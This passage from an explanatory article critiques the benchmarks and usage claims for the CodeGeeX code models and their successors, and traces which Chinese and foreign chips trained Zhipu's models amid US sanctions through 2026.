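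In one of their examples, the task is to return the distinct numbers in a list in sorted order. A smaller CodeGen model wrote a Java program that removes the duplicates but never sorts. The program passes the HumanEval-X tests because the Java structure it uses happens to return small positive numbers in order, but it fails when the list contains negative numbers. Published HumanEval-X scores are therefore probably somewhat too high for every model.

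Another concern is contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training. HumanEval had been public for nine months when CodeGeeX's training began, and Zheng and colleagues describe no step that removed its problems from their data. The StarCoder team, by contrast, deleted 558 Python files that matched problems from HumanEval or other common tests. Any leak would mainly affect Python scores, where most of CodeGeeX's lead over CodeGen lies, but CodeGen may have had the same advantage. The C++, Java, JavaScript and Go versions were new, so contamination was probably less of a problem with them than with the original for the models of 2022. They have been online since then, and later models may well have trained on them.

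The test is now too easy for good models. GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the Python problems and 72.6% of the Go problems at the first attempt in 2023, and Muennighoff and colleagues warned that HumanEval might soon stop being useful. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that an Italian model with 16 billion parameters solves 92.0% of the Python problems within eight attempts, though it is not among the strongest models compared. CodeGeeX needed 100 attempts to reach 61%. The leading models of 2026 presumably solve nearly all the problems in all five languages, so the remaining differences between them may reflect faulty tests as much as ability.

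### The free plug-ins

Most CodeGeeX users accessed it through free plug-ins for code editors. The first was for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and versions for the JetBrains editors and Tencent's browser-based Cloud Studio followed. The plug-ins could complete a line, write a function from a comment, translate code and explain it. Users could also write their own prompts. For example, if a user supplied one function with a line-by-line explanation, the model could continue the pattern and explain another function in a similar way.

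In their 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues report that tens of thousands of users each sent more than 250 requests on an average weekday, and that the model generated 4.7 billion tokens a week. These figures show heavy use, but they do not measure how much of the output people kept.

The team also surveyed 168 users, including students, researchers and several kinds of professional developer. On average across programming languages, 83.4% thought CodeGeeX improved their efficiency at least slightly. Students and researchers were more satisfied than professional developers. The team suspects this is because public code contains many teaching and research projects, while companies keep their production code private.

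Based on this, the team claims in the paper's abstract that CodeGeeX "can help to increase coding efficiency for 83.4% of its users", but the survey cannot support that claim. Nobody timed any work or counted finished tasks. The respondents had chosen to use the tool, and they probably included few people who had tried it and given up. An instant suggestion may also seem to save time even if checking and correcting it takes longer than writing the code would have. To measure the effect, the team would have had to randomly assign similar programmers to work with or without the plug-in, then compare their speed and the quality of their results.

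The answers by language are another reason for doubt. Users rated the tool especially helpful in languages including Go and C#, and the authors link this to the amount of training data. But Go was the model's weakest language on HumanEval-X, and C# made up about 0.01% of its training data. Either very few people answered for these languages, or their impressions had little to do with how well the model wrote code in them.

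The plug-in still exists in 2026, although it no longer uses the 13-billion-parameter model. Real Python wrote in August that recent versions had code review, test generation and an agent mode for multi-step tasks. It is unclear how actively Zhipu maintains the plug-in. Ecosyste.ms' *AMiner/codegeex*, an undated record of its releases on the Open VSX registry, lists about 52,500 total downloads and a latest version that was seven months old at the time. Open VSX mainly serves alternatives to Microsoft's editor, so releases elsewhere may have been more frequent.

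Zhipu also has a newer coding tool, ZCode, which reached version 4.0.0 in November 2026 according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes*. In September, Li (2026) reported in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* that the tool had been packaging users' local code and trying to upload it. Zhipu removed the upload function, published the source code and denied having trained on the data. However, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) notes that the company had not released the full audit reports.

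## CodeGeeX2, CodeGeeX4 and Chinese compute independence

### CodeGeeX2

Zhipu and Tsinghua released CodeGeeX2-6B in July 2023. It has less than half as many parameters as the first CodeGeeX but writes better code. They made it by further training their chat model, ChatGLM2-6B, to predict the next token in 600 billion tokens of code, a step called continued pre-training.

ChatGLM2-6B had already gone through 1.4 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, according to its model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the two stages together took about:

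6 × 6 billion × (1.4 trillion + 0.6 trillion) ≈ 7.2 × 10²²

Training the first CodeGeeX took 6.6 × 10²² operations, so the total hardly changed. But the code stage accounts for only 30% of the new total, and the developers had already done the rest when they built the chat model. They also trained a smaller model on more tokens, and a smaller model needs less compute and memory to run. THUDM puts the memory requirement at 6 GB after quantisation, compared with 14.7 GB for the 8-bit version of the first model. The maximum sequence length rose from 2,048 tokens to 8,192.

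In Python, pass@1 rose from 22.9% to 35.9%. THUDM also advertises an overall gain of 107% over the first model. This is the mean of the relative gains in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Rust, in that order:

(57 + 71 + 54 + 83 + 56 + 321) ÷ 6 = 107

The Rust gain equals the other five combined, so Rust accounts for half of the advertised figure. Rust made up only 0.3% of the first model's training data. That model's Rust score was presumably very low, and a model that starts near zero can quadruple its score by solving a few more problems. Without Rust, the mean gain is 64%. The other five gains, applied to the first model's published scores, imply an average pass@1 of about 30%, up from 18.4%, which is still a large improvement for a model half the size.

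The Chinese text on the model card also claims that CodeGeeX2 beats the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder by nearly 10%. In Python the lead is 2.3 percentage points, or about 7%. In C++ the advertised gain implies a CodeGeeX2 score of about 29%, below the 31.55% that StarCoder's makers reported on a slightly different version of the problems. The English text claims only that CodeGeeX2 surpasses StarCoder "for some tasks", which is more accurate.

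The licence was looser than before. Researchers could use the weights freely, and companies could apply for commercial use by filling in a registration form.

### CodeGeeX4

The CodeGeeX team built CodeGeeX4-ALL-9B the same way a year later, by continuing to train a general model, GLM-4-9B, on code. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens, enough for many project files at once, and handles jobs for which developers often used separate models. It completes code, chats about it and answers questions about a whole repository (all the files of a project). It can also make function calls, writing requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, for example by searching the web. With a code interpreter attached, the software runs the model's program and returns the result, which the first CodeGeeX could not use.

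The card for *CodeGeeX4* compares it with three larger models. The closest match is Codestral-22B, a code model from the French company Mistral.

| Test | What the model has to do | CodeGeeX4-ALL-9B | Codestral-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | write short Python functions | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| MBPP | write simple Python programs | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| NaturalCodeBench | handle requests based on real users' questions | 40.4 | 46.0 |
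| LiveCodeBench | solve recent programming-contest problems | 28.5 | 35.3 |
| HumanEval, fill in the middle | supply missing code inside a function | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| CRUXEval-O | predict a program's output | 47.1 | 51.3 |

CodeGeeX4 leads on HumanEval by two problems out of 164. It trails on the other five tests by 2.5 to 6.8 points, with the largest gap on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are the newest and so the least likely to have been in any model's training data. These are good results for a model with less than half of Codestral's parameters. However, the scores on the model card cannot support the developers' claim that CodeGeeX4 is the most powerful code model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because the other three models all have at least 22 billion.

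Because CodeGeeX4 has its own licence, downloading the weights does not by itself give a company the right to build a product on them.

### Which chips trained the successors

Neither successor's model card lists the chips used for training. THUDM's description of CodeGeeX2 on Hugging Face is nearly the same as its Chinese notes on GitHub, but it omits the remark about Ascend in both Chinese and English. That remark contrasts a chip with a model architecture, so it implies but does not state that CodeGeeX2 used other hardware.

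Huawei's own code is further evidence of this. On 1 September 2023, five weeks after CodeGeeX2's release, Huawei published code for fine-tuning the model on its Ascend chips, using its Ascend account on the code-sharing site GitCode. The code uses PyTorch, not MindSpore, and users have to download the trained weights and replace several library files by hand. The troubleshooting notes cover an operation that fails on a single chip and fast routines that users must switch off if their version of Huawei's software lacks them. After 100 training steps, the model scored 0.37 at pass@1 on Ascend and 0.35 on a GPU, so the chips ran the training correctly. Huawei left the speed figures for both blank.

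Ascend was never the laboratory's only route, since it was training GLM-130B on A100s in the same months as the 2022 Ascend run. By 2023 the team also had a strong chat model to start from, which would have taken less compute than training from scratch on any hardware. The low utilisation of the 2022 run is some evidence that the team tried Ascend once and gave it up, but it is not enough to establish that.

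### Who designed, made and programmed the chips

The first CodeGeeX was independent of foreign technology in some parts of its hardware and software but not in others. Huawei designed the Ascend 910 but owns no factory that could have made it. TSMC manufactured the chip in Taiwan, using a process that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* identifies as N7+, one of TSMC's 7-nanometre generations. In 2020 the US government barred chipmakers that use American equipment from producing Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The 1,536 Ascend 910s that trained CodeGeeX therefore almost certainly came from a Taiwanese factory, from a stock Huawei could no longer replenish there.

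The origin of the later versions is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports the common belief that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the 910B's main die, or piece of silicon, and notes that it is much larger than the original. Larger dies generally mean fewer chips per wafer, with defects spoiling a larger share of them. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* says that the analysis firm TechInsights reportedly traced the processor to TSMC. The article considers it impossible that Huawei used an intermediary to get such a complex design past TSMC unnoticed.

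Analysts now think Huawei did something like this on a large scale. They estimate that it obtained nearly 3 million TSMC dies through the Chinese company Sophgo before TSMC cut Sophgo off, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. Both accounts of the 910B may therefore be true of different batches. TechInsights also took apart the newer 910C and found parts from TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Strom's *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*.

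The Korean parts are high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 rules, so these are probably old stock too. Notebookcheck expects memory to be the bottleneck in Huawei's production, while SMIC still struggles to get enough working chips from its 7-nanometre process. Huawei nevertheless planned to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by Particle News. For comparison, China's data centres received about 2 million AI accelerators of all kinds in the first half of that year.

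The first CodeGeeX was more independent in its software than in the manufacture of its chips. Huawei developed both MindSpore and CANN, the layer beneath it that passes instructions to the chips. Tech Wire Asia describes CANN as a competitor to CUDA, the NVIDIA toolkit that Chinese developers had long relied on. Huawei has since put more effort into making Ascend work with widely used tools developed abroad, as the PyTorch version of the CodeGeeX2 code suggests. This makes Ascend less self-contained but much easier to adopt. Because the tools are open source, a foreign government would find it hard to cut off access to them.

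### Sanctions and GLM-Image

Chinese laboratories could still legally buy the A100 when CodeGeeX was training. The US government restricted its sale to China in October 2022, within weeks of the model's release, and later tightened the rules several times. In January 2025 it added Zhipu to the Entity List, which bars companies from selling Zhipu American technology without a licence. The restrictions gave Zhipu a much stronger reason to use Chinese chips than the CodeGeeX team had in 2022.

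A year later Zhipu and Huawei released GLM-Image, a text-to-image model trained on Huawei's Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) describes it as the first state-of-the-art multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) trained fully on Chinese chips. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* calls it "China's first fully domestically-trained AI model". That broader claim is wrong, because CodeGeeX came out more than three years before GLM-Image, and PanGu-α came out nearly five years before it.

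Training GLM-Image "fully" on Ascend chips does not mean that the text model it was built from was also trained on them. GLM-Image has a 9-billion-parameter part that plans the picture and a 7-billion-parameter part that turns the plan into pixels. vLLM's *GLM Image* explains that the planning part started from the finished weights of GLM-4-9B-0414, a text model. The first CodeGeeX started from random values, so the claim that it was trained on Ascend covers all of its pre-training.

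### Did Chinese chips train GLM-5?

The confusion grew with GLM-5, a large language model Zhipu released in February 2026. A Hugging Face post titled *GLM-5* credits Reuters with reporting that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. But on the day of the release, Reuters reported, citing a company statement, that Zhipu was using Chinese chips "for inference", meaning to run the model. Reuters listed Ascend alongside products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin.

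Zhipu and Tsinghua's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), is consistent with Reuters' account. Its section on Chinese hardware covers running the finished model on chips from seven makers. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion for each token. To fit it on a single Ascend server, the engineers stored most of the parameters as 4-bit numbers. They also used kernel fusion, as the CodeGeeX team had, to merge 13 small operations into one. They report that one Chinese server now performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters", but they don't specify the GPUs.

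The account of GLM-5's training suggests that the team used NVIDIA chips for at least some of the reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The team compared several routines for picking out the most relevant earlier tokens. Versions written in CUDA, NVIDIA's software, made the model deteriorate within a few steps, so the team chose a slower PyTorch routine that always gives the same result for the same input. This evidence is not conclusive, because some Chinese chips can run converted CUDA code, and it does not show which chips were used for pre-training. No good source supports the claim that GLM-5 was developed without NVIDIA technology.

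### Training on Chinese chips in late 2026

In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) wrote in June that Chinese companies had widely adopted domestic chips for inference (running trained models), but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the hardest stage to move to Chinese chips because it needs the most computing power and requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks.

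*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) lists several more recent examples. It was published in Global Times, a state-owned newspaper with an interest in presenting the effort as a success. In June, Meituan, best known for food delivery, completed the full training of LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance's research division confirmed that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The article does not identify the chips in either case.

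The clearest successor to CodeGeeX is Xing4.1-Preview, which the state-owned operator China Telecom released in early December. According to media reports cited by Chi and Xu, the company trained it from the start on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore. It has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion at a time. In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the status of its training cluster for three days, which is more evidence than most companies offer. Its engineers and Huawei's raised training speed by 15 to 30% by adjusting the model's design to suit Ascend, which is strong at large matrix multiplications but relatively weak at vector operations, the simple number-by-number steps that also slowed CodeGeeX.

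These runs strengthen the case that CodeGeeX was an early demonstration of something that works. The team trained a competitive model from scratch on Huawei's chips and framework while NVIDIA's were still on sale, and the combination of Ascend and MindSpore that it helped to debug is still in use at several times the scale. But the size of the 2022 run limits how much it could prove. By the same six-operation rule, GLM-5's base model took about 100 times as much arithmetic:

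6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

At the average speed of the CodeGeeX run, its 1,536 chips would have needed about 18 years for this. A Chinese developer in 2026 has better chips and many more of them, but relying on domestic chips still has drawbacks. Yan Junjie, the founder of China's MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 in December and blamed limited computing power. Gary Ng, an economist whom Shen quotes, expects Chinese laboratories to develop more slowly than American ones while they depend on local suppliers. He argues that in return China gets a complete AI supply chain of its own, which few countries have.

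Zhipu faces the same trade-off. 可 (2026) reports in *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* that an analyst at an August results meeting asked whether the company could do anything but post-training, since GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all reuse the base model it finished in January. Jie Tang, who had led the CodeGeeX project, replied that this was deliberate because, with limited computing power and data, simply making the base model bigger would bring little benefit. A larger base model was nevertheless already under way.

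Zhipu has largely switched to Chinese chips for inference, with about 100,000 in use. That month it also served all test traffic for a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese hardware, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). It may soon switch to Chinese chips for training too. In July, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Zhipu had completed a one-gigawatt computing centre with only Chinese chips, where it would both train and run GLM models. Zhipu had also bought XCore Sigma, a company that writes compilers and other software to get more work out of AI chips from different makers.
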